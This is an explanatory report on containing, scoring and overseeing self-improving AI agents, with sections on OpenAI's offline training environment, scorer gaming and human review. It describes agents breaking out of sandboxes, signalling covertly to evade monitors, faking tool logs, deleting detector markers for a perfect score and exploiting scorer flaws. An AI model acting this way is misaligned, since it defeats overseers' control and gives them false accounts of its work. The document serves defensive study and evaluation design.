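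In July, OpenAI described a case closer to self-improvement, an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model invented a new schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and got a significant improvement. This is ordinary AI research, which a self-improving system might well be asked to do. OpenAI also cites the evaluation as an example of the model's persistence. Earlier models would stop when they hit a restriction and return to the user, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. An agent may therefore test its sandbox when a restriction blocks a step in a useful task, even if the task doesn't involve hacking.

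The AISI case shows that instructions cannot replace a barrier. Writing "do not use the internet" in the agent's prompt does not block access, and in a scaffold experiment the agent may be allowed to edit that prompt. The package service and the DNS opening show that "offline" has to cover every connection, including those that exist for the researcher's convenience. The September timeline shows that people should rehearse stopping a run, because even a good alarm is of limited use if the stop fails.

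Self-improvement also makes a breach harder to clean up. In an ordinary evaluation, the agent's behaviour ends with the run, but a self-improving agent may have written a workaround for a restriction into its own code, where its descendants can inherit it. After a breach, someone has to stop the run and also freeze the archive, so that no later agent inherits from the one that got out until people have reviewed it.

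### OpenAI's redesigned training environment

On October 23, OpenAI described the containment system it now uses for frontier training and most evaluation. Many of its newer models are meant to browse websites and operate applications, so they need practice, but practicing on the live internet puts other people's systems at risk. OpenAI therefore uses an offline environment, which it already had in use in September. Agents there can search and browse a large indexed collection of saved web pages without touching a real site. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, and may communicate only with agents they are authorized to contact.

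OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several barriers around this offline environment: sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If one barrier fails, the others should hold or at least raise an alarm.

Since August, OpenAI has also run classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Those systems check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of problems such as unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. According to Help Net Security, this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

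During the September pause, OpenAI tried to break its own defences, a step the smaller experiments do not report. It assembled teams of agents powered by its most capable cyber models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an unreleased internal model, and told them to reach the real internet, cross an internal security boundary, or contact an agent that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI gave them the system's source code, configuration and documentation, so the result would not depend on keeping the design secret. 程 reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, worth tens of millions of yuan, or millions of US dollars.

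The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them out of the virtual machines and onto the host computers. They found weaknesses in almost all the support services that need some network connection, such as logging and authentication, and these weaknesses gave them limited access to the internet. They also found that agents on shared hardware could signal to one another without a network. When OpenAI began to monitor one way of doing this, 程 writes, the agents switched to others.

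ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that none of the ways onto the internet that the agents discovered was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. The sandbox alone therefore did not contain these models. OpenAI's case for safety depends on the monitors detecting a breach and on someone acting on what they detect, which is the step that failed in September.

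Some of the repairs help people outside OpenAI. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* lists security patches for the Linux kernel, Docker's Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers, which are among the usual tools for building a sandbox on a small budget. A research group benefits only if it updates its software, and sometimes even that isn't enough. The red-teaming agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Brotli's source code was corrected in February, before anyone knew the error was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time, so people who installed only official releases still had the flaw. Users can't be expected to patch a flaw that hasn't been announced, which is a good reason to build a sandbox with several layers.

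OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1. It has reserved computing power for continuous testing of this kind, and the results are now part of the safety case, the documented argument that a training run or evaluation can go ahead securely.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The closest thing to an outside check is a pilot review earlier in 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. According to the same article, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized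 activity by its agents.

OpenAI's system isn't physically disconnected from the outside world. The company says complete isolation isn't currently feasible because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. It also accepts that stronger models may find new weaknesses. It plans to keep frontier training offline until its safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it hasn't said what improvements would qualify. Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie.

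The policy was still in place on November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. That statement concludes from the Hugging Face breach that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain a highly capable model. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools, and relies most heavily on the sandbox during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave.

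### An acceptance checklist for a small group

A group with one server and a few hundred dollars can replace most of its declarations about its sandbox with tests, even though it cannot use hundreds of billions of tokens to attack it. The cheapest method is for a person to write a short test program and run it inside the sandbox, exactly where the agent will run. The program tries each forbidden action in a harmless form, and every attempt should fail. The group should also run the program once outside the sandbox, where the attempts should succeed, because a typing error in the test could otherwise look like a working barrier.

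The tests need repeating whenever someone changes the image, the relay or the host, or switches to a stronger foundation model. A stronger model may be able to escape a sandbox that contained the previous one. The group should have a dated record of every result below before the first run.

| Item | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the host | A complete list of the files, devices and services that the sandbox shares with the host, with a reason for each, which someone other than the builder has checked; current versions of the isolation software |
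| Fresh environment for each run | The test program leaves a marker file and a background process in one run, and the next run finds neither |
| Read-only system, hidden material absent | Writing outside the working directory fails; a full file listing shows no scorer and no held-out tasks |
| No network | Web requests, DNS lookups and connections to neighbouring machines all fail, and the firewall's log shows each attempt; the relay rejects every destination except the model provider |
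| No credentials inside | A search of files, environment settings and repository configuration finds no keys; a worthless decoy key raises an alert when the test program uses it |
| Limits on time, memory and spending | Three test programs each exceed one limit, and each stops along with everything it started; a run also ends when its supervising program dies |
| Separate scoring | A solution gets the same score with and without a leftover process in the agent's sandbox; a solution that tries to make a connection during scoring fails |
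| Record outside the agent's reach | The test program erases its own log, and the outside record still shows every command |
| Alarm and stop | A rehearsal with a staged violation, with times for the alert, the start of human review and the complete stop |
| Exceptions to the network rule | For each connected agent, a written reason, a list of permitted sites and a log of requests that a person has read |
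| Deliberate break-out attempt | A colleague, or a coding agent at least as capable as the one in the experiment, spends a fixed amount of time on a disposable copy of the sandbox with the configuration in hand; the group keeps the findings, the fixes and the result of a second attempt |

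## Keeping the system from gaming its score

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but an agent can game its score without leaving the sandbox. Because the loop keeps changes that score well, it will keep a change that exploits a flaw in the scorer just as it would keep a real improvement, even if the agent found the exploit by accident.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a trick raises an agent's measured score from 40% to 60% without making it any better at programming. If the agent has no children yet, its weight in the draw rises 2.7-fold, from 0.27 to 0.73, and any children it later has will inherit the trick. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single gamed solution can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search nearly meaningless.

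### The faked test logs

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped calling its tools when its input grew very long, and instead wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one example, it produced a log of six passing tests for a change to Django, a Python web framework, although no test had run. It also explained what each test had supposedly verified and why the running time was a suspiciously short 0.001 seconds. Sakana AI adds that such logs became part of the agent's later input, so the agent then treated its changes as having passed.

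The researchers then asked the system to fix the fault and scored it on the result. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could earn two points on each. It earned the first point if its log contained no invented tool use. If it earned that point, it could earn the second by using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

The researchers had the agent's code write special markers whenever a tool really ran, so that they could detect invented tool use. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from it while it edited itself.

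Two agents stood out over 150 cycles. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67, or five of the six available points, without gaming the test. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls, which made invented calls easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text when no tool had run. These remedies reduced the number of invented calls but did not eliminate them.

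Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the detector checked for, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying fault remained.

The lineage exposed this because it contained the code change behind every agent. The researchers could open the last edit before the perfect score and see that it had removed the markers. A hurried reviewer might still have missed this, since the edit replaced the markers with a tidier, structured record and looked like routine cleanup. The code doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the detector, and the loop would have rewarded the edit either way. A perfect score after two small changes is a good reason to read those changes first.

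Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they left the checking functions visible. Hiding them helped, but although the agent could not reach the detector, it could still edit the code that produced the markers the detector relied on. If the outer loop had recorded the tool calls itself, deleting the markers would have gained the agent nothing.

### Four gamed scorers in the Infinity Machine

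The Infinity Machine keeps its record of tool calls out of the agent's reach, and its search agents cannot edit the scorer. They still gamed it four times, usually within a single iteration. The tasks were to find the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers, to find a larger quantum error-correcting code, and to find signs of planets in the recorded brightness of stars. In the planet search, a program that Ganesan calls the referee judged each claimed detection.

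| Scorer | What went wrong | What Ganesan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter counter for the adding network | A network appeared to have one parameter because the counter ignored constants that did the work of parameters | The counter includes those constants, which gives five |
| Partial credit for the quantum code | An unconfirmed code of dimension 25 scored 0.813, above a confirmed code of dimension 24 at 0.80 | Partial credit starts only much closer to a valid code |
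| First planet referee | It accepted "transits" 500–1,200% deep, although a planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light, and about 90 easy detections of double stars | Physical limits, plus tests for sudden steps and for faults shared by neighbouring stars |
| Second planet referee | One agent submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs, types of claim with no cap on their credit | At least three dips for a planet claim, and caps on the other types |

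Across the fourteen problems in the main campaign, 39 of 104 recorded runs beat their parent's score. Eight of those 39 did so wholly or partly because of a scorer flaw that Ganesan later fixed. About one in five apparent improvements was at least partly false, even though the project's operator was watching for this problem. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox but did not search the logs systematically for one, so the true count may be higher.

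In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the trick in writing. One listed it under "review risk" in its final message, and the other described its plan in its notebook. Ganesan concludes that reading the notebooks is a way to detect gaming with little effort. It is worth doing, but it would have failed in the faked-log case, where the agent's written account was false.

### Recomputing the score out of reach

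The most basic defence is to compute the score somewhere the agent cannot change. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that evolves an agent's scaffold for several goals at once. The system saves a copy of the scorer, the task definitions and the tests before every edit and restores them afterwards, so any change the agent makes to those files disappears before the next evaluation.

The expected answers need the same protection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs without a sandbox, in which agents found the results of earlier evaluations and repeated the expected answers. The researchers caught this partly by luck, because the gamed runs passed a test case that a mistake had made impossible to pass honestly. An experimenter can plant a few impossible cases on purpose and keep them out of the reported score. A pass on one means something is wrong with the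 agent, the scorer or the isolation.

Recomputing a score does not correct a bad scoring rule. In all four of Ganesan's incidents, the scorer ran as written. The same problem arises when a foundation model does the grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes another case, in which a defect-finding agent got a higher score after a change to its wording, although it had not tampered with anything and its precision in identifying defects stayed the same. If a model does the grading, the experiment also needs a measure that wording can't affect, such as the number of known defects the agent finds.

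### Keeping some tasks private

The next defence is to let the agent work towards one score while the loop selects on another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built their system, AIDE², around this split. Its research agents try to improve a piece of code and see a public score for each attempt. When an agent has spent its budget, it hands in one solution for each task, and the outer loop scores these on private data:

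g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here *r₁* to *r_T* are the private scores on the *T* tasks and *g* is the agent's grade. The loop adopts a rewrite of the agent only if the rewrite's grade is higher than the best so far, so a trick that raises only the public score doesn't help a rewrite get adopted. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

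The private grade has a weaker form of the same problem, because the loop picks the highest of many grades and the agent that proposes rewrites can see the grades of earlier versions. Srikanth and colleagues therefore do not treat the rise in *g* as proof of general improvement. They tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that were not used for selection, and the final version matched or beat a research agent that people had developed over two years. An experiment therefore needs three sets of tasks: one for the agent to work on, one for choosing between agents, and one that nobody uses until the end. *Hyperagents* has all three for paper review and for grading mathematics, where its researchers thought overfitting was most likely.

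Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on writing fast programs for graphics processors, a kind of task the loop had never used for selection. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. This is encouraging because the grade did not reward honesty on those tasks. However, the result comes from one run, and an agent that still games about a third of these tasks needs every other defence as well.

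*Hyperagents* states that withholding test tasks prevents leaks but "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy", the score that guides the search. If that score is inflated, agents that game it can keep becoming parents throughout the run, and the test set reveals this only at the end. In *Harmony Harness*, one variant used reward hacking to get a perfect safety score on the tasks that guided the search, with no gain in security elsewhere. The paper therefore does not treat its own system's score of 93.3 on those tasks as evidence by itself. It relies instead on held-out scores of 86.7 on similar tasks and 66.7 on less similar ones, and on a test with a different benchmark.

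### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A group evolves a coding agent for 60 cycles, producing one new agent per cycle. The loop selects agents by their scores on 60 public tasks. Every 20 cycles, an outside program also scores the leading agent on 200 held-out tasks, and it never passes the result to the loop.

| Leading agent after | Public tasks solved | Held-out tasks solved |
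|---|---:|---:|
| 0 cycles | 30 of 60 (50%) | 98 of 200 (49%) |
| 20 cycles | 33 of 60 (55%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |
| 40 cycles | 46 of 60 (77%) | 101 of 200 (50.5%) |
| 60 cycles | 48 of 60 (80%) | 99 of 200 (49.5%) |

The public score rises by 30 points and the held-out score by half a point. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the held-out tasks are not simply harder. Chance could be hiding a small gain. The standard error of a score, a measure of how much it varies by luck, is

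√(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. With *p* near 0.5 and 200 tasks, it comes to about 3.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so the group can't rule out a real gain of up to roughly 10 points. It can rule out a gain of 30.

Part of the rise in the public score could be due to chance. With only 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 points. If all 60 new agents had a true success rate of 50%, and their scores varied independently, the best of them would still score about 2.3 standard errors above average, or 65%. Selection alone could therefore produce a 15-point gain without any real improvement, but it would be very unlikely to produce a score of 80%.

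The group can check whether the score was luck by running the last agent again on the same public tasks. A lucky score would fall back towards 50%. If the agent instead solves 47 of 60, its code does something that works on these tasks and not on others. The code may contain solutions that fit only the public tasks, or it may exploit the scorer. To tell which, someone has to read the newly solved tasks and check whether the solutions do what the tasks require.

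The public score jumped between cycles 20 and 40, so the search for a cause should start there. The group can trace the last agent's lineage backwards, rescoring each ancestor until it finds the edit where the jump occurred. Until someone explains that edit, the group can honestly report only "no measurable improvement".

It would be a mistake to try to save the experiment by choosing the cycle 20 agent for having solved 104 held-out tasks. Its lead over the other agents could easily be due to chance, and using the held-out tasks to choose an agent would make them another selection set. The group would then need new held-out tasks.

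A gain that shrinks on a larger test can still be partly real. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, about two-thirds of the gain on the small set that guided the search carried over to the full benchmark.

A private split can fail to expose a faulty scorer when the public split uses the same one. Under the first planet referee, one list of claimed detections scored 94.5 in public and 77.5 on hidden observations. Under the stricter second referee, the same list scored 30.5 and 21.75. The flaw had more than tripled both scores, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Many of Ganesan's other tasks have no hidden data, and their "private" score comes from running the same scorer again.

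### Testing the scorer before the search

Someone has to test the scorer itself. This matters most in the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, where an agent writes the scorer and no person approves it.

The agent that writes the scorer must supply at least four cases with known answers to calibrate it. The scorer must give each valid case exactly its stated value, and it must either reject each invalid case or score it no better than the starting solution. The scale must also extend beyond the current record so that a solution that beats the record gets a better score than one that matches it.

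For noisy data, calibration gives error rates instead of a simple pass. The final planet referee accepted 47 of 60 catalogued candidates from one source, 30 of 49 known planets from another, and none of 80 random fakes. It is a strict scorer that rejects many genuine signals. But random fakes are much easier to reject than claims from an agent looking for a loophole, so calibration can miss flaws that its cases don't cover.

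The adversarial audit looks for those flaws by having a fresh agent try to construct invalid solutions that the scorer will accept with a score at or above the record. The kernel runs every attempt through the scorer. If the scorer accepts even one, it fails the audit and goes back to its author for repair, for up to three rounds. In the three autonomous runs, the auditors made between 18 and 24 attempts each, and the scorers rejected all of them.

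In the first run, where the task was to build a large error-correcting code, the auditor's check on the current record caught an error. The scorer's author had taken 215 words as the record, but the auditor found a public code with 223. Without that check, the search could have rediscovered a known code and reported it as new. The audit still covers only the flaws the auditor can come up with, and a clean result means just that one agent failed to find a flaw in the time it had.

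After the search, another agent does a blind check. It receives the problem statement and the best solution but never sees the scorer. It writes its own checking program, tests the program on made-up cases, and uses it to evaluate the solution. The kernel then compares the result with the scorer's. This catches a scorer that accepts invalid solutions, because the second program is unlikely to have the same bug. It doesn't catch an error in the problem statement, because both programs are based on that statement.

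### How a reversed score passed every check

The sorting-network run, in which the scorer gave better networks lower scores, went through all of these steps.

Calibration confirmed that each network had the stated number of comparators, but did not check which network scored higher. The auditor assumed the scale ran in the intended direction and reported a score of 0.545 for the record network, but the system had recorded 0.4545. The two figures add up to about one, as they would if someone had read the scale backwards. The agent that wrote the final report noticed the disagreement and used the recorded figure without finding the cause.

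The blind checker correctly confirmed that the network sorts every possible input with 180 comparators. But the checker receives only the highest-scoring solution. If the search had found a network with 179 comparators, the system would have ranked it below its parent and left it in the archive, unchecked and unreported.

Ganesan proposes fixing this by having calibration confirm that better cases get higher scores. The calibration set already included valid networks with 180, 181 and 186 comparators, so comparing their scores would have exposed the mistake before the search began.

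### Catching gaming during the run

Checks before and after a run leave a long stretch in which gamed agents can reproduce. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, therefore inspects each candidate as it arrives. Once a candidate has passed its evaluation, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper bars flagged candidates from becoming parents. (Whether to adopt a change that raises no flag is a separate decision.)

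The inspector is a foundation model too, so it can miss a gamed solution or flag a legitimate but unusual one. The edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers would be a good test of the inspector, because it looked like ordinary maintenance. A group can test its inspector by adding solutions it already knows to be gamed or legitimate to the inspector's queue, much as it would calibrate a scorer.

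After a loophole in the scorer is fixed, new scores can't be compared with old ones. Ganesan therefore rescored old solutions under the new rules, which revealed the drop from 94.5 to 30.5. A self-improvement experiment has more to redo, because the old scores also determined which agents became parents. Rescoring the archive corrects future choices of parent, but the descendants of an agent that gamed the scorer still carry its code.

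*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents, so that the agents face a changing test. This could close loopholes faster than a person can, but an evaluator might drift towards rewarding what the agents already do well. The system therefore promotes a new evaluator only after comparing it with an anchor, a standard outside the loop. The anchor has to stay in the fixed core and needs the same calibration and auditing as any other scorer.

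## Accepting, reviewing and reversing changes

Even with a sound scorer, researchers have to decide how good a change must be before the system adopts it, and how to undo it if it turns out badly. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds almost any child that can still edit code to its archive, which makes sense because the archive is meant to preserve unpromising starting points. A version that will replace the one in use needs a stricter acceptance gate. Ganesan gives the thresholds for the Infinity Machine's gate, which is of this stricter kind.

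### One change at the Infinity Machine's gate

A meta agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 searches the records of recent runs for weaknesses and proposes one edit to the genome, the editable part of the system. It submits the edit with a manifest that lists the evidence for the weakness, its likely cause and the tasks the edit should fix.

The kernel first checks that an edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome. It then runs the edited system on two sets of small programming tasks and compares it with the incumbent, the version currently in use. The held-in set contains CSV parsing, route planning and graph colouring, and the held-out set contains interval merging and bin packing. The edited system fails if it scores more than 0.03 below the incumbent on either set, or if it costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If it scores more than 0.3 higher, the kernel sets it aside for a person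 to review.

Here are three invented candidates. Their incumbent scores 0.60 on the held-in tasks and 0.62 on the held-out tasks, and costs $2.70 to evaluate.

| Candidate edit | Files | Held-in | Held-out | Cost | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A time limit for shell commands | 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 | $3.00 | Accepted |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | $3.10 | Rejected |
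| A new routine for handing in solutions | 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | $2.20 | Held for review |

The time limit lowers the held-out score by 0.02, which is within the tolerance. The worked examples raise the held-in score more than the time limit does, but they lower the held-out score by 0.07, so they probably fit the held-in problems too closely.

The new hand-in routine could be a good repair or a trick. If the incumbent was saving correct solutions in the wrong format, one small fix could explain the whole gain. DGM-Hyperagents' starting agent, for example, scored zero at grading mathematics because of its answer format. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent also got a perfect score after two small edits, and it did so by defeating its detector. The reviewer should read the changed file, then open several newly solved tasks and check that the solutions do what the tasks require.

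So far, only one real change has reached the grading stage. It added four lessons to the system's playbook, such as trying a narrow family of solutions for about a minute before spending the whole budget on it. The held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the kernel rejected the change because the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, 2.02 times the incumbent's. Each task ran only once, and Ganesan considers the gain within the noise.

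The review threshold was also too high for any candidate to trigger human review against this incumbent. Scores can't exceed 1, so a candidate can beat an incumbent at 0.927 by at most 0.073, and can't beat one at 1.000. A group copying the gate could instead hold for human review any change that closes more than half the remaining gap to a perfect score.

### Small losses that add up

Once the system adopts the time limit from the example, the next candidate has to match a held-out score of 0.60 instead of 0.62. If the gate always compares a candidate with the latest version, ten accepted drops of 0.03 would lower a score from 0.90 to 0.60.

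Ganesan also lists a "minimum gain" of 0 among the gate's settings but doesn't define how it combines with the 0.03 tolerance. If it applies only to the held-in score, the held-out score can still gradually fall while the held-in score rises, which is a sign of overfitting. If it applies to both, the tolerance has no effect. The system has never adopted a change of its own, so this drift hasn't happened.

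The other limits have the same weakness. If each accepted change makes the system cost 1.5 times as much as before, it costs 7.6 times as much after five changes and about 58 times as much after ten. Two successive gains of 0.2 add up to 0.4 without anyone reviewing either.

Researchers who study updates to medical software call this gradual loss "bio-creep", as Wu, Yin and colleagues note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2026). A simple remedy is to also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the last version a person approved. If the total permitted loss from that reference is 0.03, a candidate that loses a second 0.03 fails. The kernel should rerun the reference on the same tasks each time, because the reference's old score may have been lucky. The kernel can cap total cost in the same way, and hold a candidate for review if its gain since the last approval is too large.

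### A shared budget for false acceptances

A fixed reference doesn't help much if chance decides who passes. Suppose a system proposes 50 useless changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Each test has the error rate its designer chose, but the loop runs so many that it will almost certainly adopt something useless.

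A Statistical Gödel Machine makes all the tests share one error budget, written δ. The original Gödel machine required a proof before each rewrite, while this one requires statistical evidence that the candidate beats the incumbent on a stated measure. One way to divide the budget is to give test number *k* a permitted error rate of

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the fiftieth 0.002%. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when added, and the total never exceeds 5% however long the system runs. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of ever adopting a non-improving change is at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

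The guarantee depends on how the experiment handles each test. Wu and colleagues require the system to freeze the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule before it draws fresh test data, and to reserve that test's share of the budget in advance. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The agent must not be able to change the evaluator, the access to test data or the budget record, and the system must install the exact version it tested.

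Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier. Each test compared a candidate with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first candidate was right where its parent was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher than its parent on the development images. In the fresh test, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the parent was right 405 times, so the system kept the parent. This shows that the procedure runs, but two decisions are far too few to measure how often it makes mistakes.

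In one set of 2,000 simulated runs in the paper, adopting whatever looked good in a quick screening led to at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. The shared budget led to none, but used about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each candidate also led to none, with fewer comparisons than the shared budget. In a noisier simulation, the shared budget cut the proportion of runs with a false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and its final performance was lower because it also rejected more real improvements.

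A coding agent would need a lot of tasks to pass such tests. A formula in the paper gives a number that is sufficient for one simple test:

n > (2 / g²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here *g* is the true gain and *β* is the chance of missing it. Under this formula, detecting an agent that solves 10 percentage points more tasks, with a 20% chance of missing it, takes about 2,000 paired tasks for the first test and 3,300 for the tenth. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored its best agents on 200 tasks. A more sensitive test could need fewer than the formula gives, but most groups still couldn't test every child this way. Requiring every child to pass would also discard the occasional low-scoring ancestor of a strong agent. It makes more sense to keep a lenient rule for entering the archive and save the large test for a version about to replace the incumbent.

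Someone has to look at more than the score, because the bound covers only the measured objective and not any damage that the score doesn't count. If the scorer has a loophole, the test can show with great confidence that the agent is better at exploiting it. Wu and colleagues also state that their result does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

### What people can inspect and undo

Most reviewers will start with the code difference, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. It helps them notice when an edit has removed logging or added a network call, but it is less useful for prompts. In one run of DGM-Hyperagents, an edit told the paper-reviewing agent to be "critical yet fair" and to "recognize strong work". A person reading the difference would probably have approved those phrases, but the next version accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy was 52%, down from 61% two versions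 earlier. *Hyperagents* reproduces the hyperagent's own diagnosis, which attributed the problem to those phrases.

Reviewers therefore need to sample transcripts, the full records of what an agent did on a task. Ganesan found several faults in the Infinity Machine's chip-design evaluator by reading logs. In one, a simulation ran but produced no output. In another, the program that counted layout errors used the design software's first pass instead of its last. Neither fault favoured a particular candidate, but both would have put wrong numbers into the results.

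Alerts can cover every action, including those no person has time to read, but they only catch what the monitor is set up to recognize. They also require a person with the authority and means to stop the run. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that a good measure of oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognize its severity. How long a run takes to stop completely also matters. In September, a run at OpenAI continued for more than two hours after a person had started reviewing the alert.

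After a stop, reviewers use the lineage to work out what to undo. They find the edit that introduced the fault, identify every descendant that inherited it, and bar those versions from becoming parents. They can then restore the last version from before the edit and run it again to confirm that it behaves as it used to. The Infinity Machine keeps its genome's full version history for this purpose.

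A family tree of agents may not be enough, because in a system like the Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues, an agent can also pick up a mistaken idea from another lineage's log. The record should therefore list all the logs and notes each edit drew on. The agent's memory also has to be restored along with its code, or the restored agent may read the bad version's conclusions and make the same edit again.

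Reversing a change to weights requires a saved copy of the earlier model. Wu and colleagues also save the optimizer state, a set of running values that affects how training continues. They check a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm that the next round starts from the model they accepted. Rolling back cannot recover money already spent or recall a message that has left the sandbox, so approval for use on real work has to be a separate decision.

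### What the experiments say about their reviewers

Published experiments describe their software in far more detail than their human oversight.

| Experiment | What people reviewed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Performance, code changes and some logs | Its safety discussion gives no names of reviewers and no count of the changes they read |
| DGM-Hyperagents | "Human oversight" throughout | Its main safety discussion does not say who did the reviewing or what they read |
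| Infinity Machine, main campaign | One operator checked every result again, read logs and gave feedback on runs | No systematic search of the logs for attempts to escape or read hidden data |
| Infinity Machine, autonomous runs | The operator wrote the goal and started the run | No human approval of the scorer; other agents and the kernel checked it |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, image classifier | The researchers fixed the rules beforehand; a program applied them | The procedure has no step in which a person approves a change |

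Ganesan gives the fullest account, including a list of what the operator did by hand. *Hyperagents* makes up for some of its vagueness by publishing all prompts, tool calls, code diffs, failures and evaluation results. Outsiders can audit these records, but publishing them doesn't prove that anyone read them during the run.

Better review records would take little extra work. For each adopted change, the lineage could include the reviewer's name, the time they spent, the files and transcripts they opened, and their decision. Later readers could then tell whether someone had examined the change or had only been in charge when it was adopted.

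### Whether people can keep up

*Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could "evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". The memory file from the paper-reviewing run contains a small example. At 1:03 a.m., the hyperagent recorded that its latest version was accepting nearly every paper. Less than three minutes later, it recorded a new prompt meant to correct this, too soon for anyone to have properly reviewed the diagnosis and the correction.

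Whether the warning holds for a whole experiment depends on the experiment's pace. The table assumes that a reviewer needs 30 minutes for a code difference and 10 minutes for a transcript. These times and the faster loop in the last row are invented. The other rows use the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of 80 versions in two weeks, and assume that every version attempts 60 tasks.

| Pace and amount of review | Reviewer hours | Staff needed |
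|---|---:|---|
| 80 versions in two weeks; every difference and 3 transcripts each | 80 | 1 person full time |
| 80 versions in two weeks; every difference and all 60 transcripts each | 840 | 10 to 11 people full time |
| A version every 10 minutes; every difference and 3 transcripts each | 144 a day | 18 people working 8 hours every day |

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes edits slowly enough that one person could read them all, so the warning doesn't yet apply to the code, though it already applies to the transcripts unless reviewers read only a sample.

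Reading a few transcripts from each version is a good way to find a fault that later versions inherit, but it will often miss the fault in the first version that has it. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of a version's transcripts. A reviewer who reads three of them has only about a 6% chance of seeing it. If all 80 versions inherit the fault, the reviewer reads 240 transcripts in total and has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

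According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that, by the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. If reviewing one engineer's code took five hours a week in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 40 hours. Cao worries, in Cybernews, that engineers in this position become "rubber stamps".

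The agents also do much work that no person reads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An online monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

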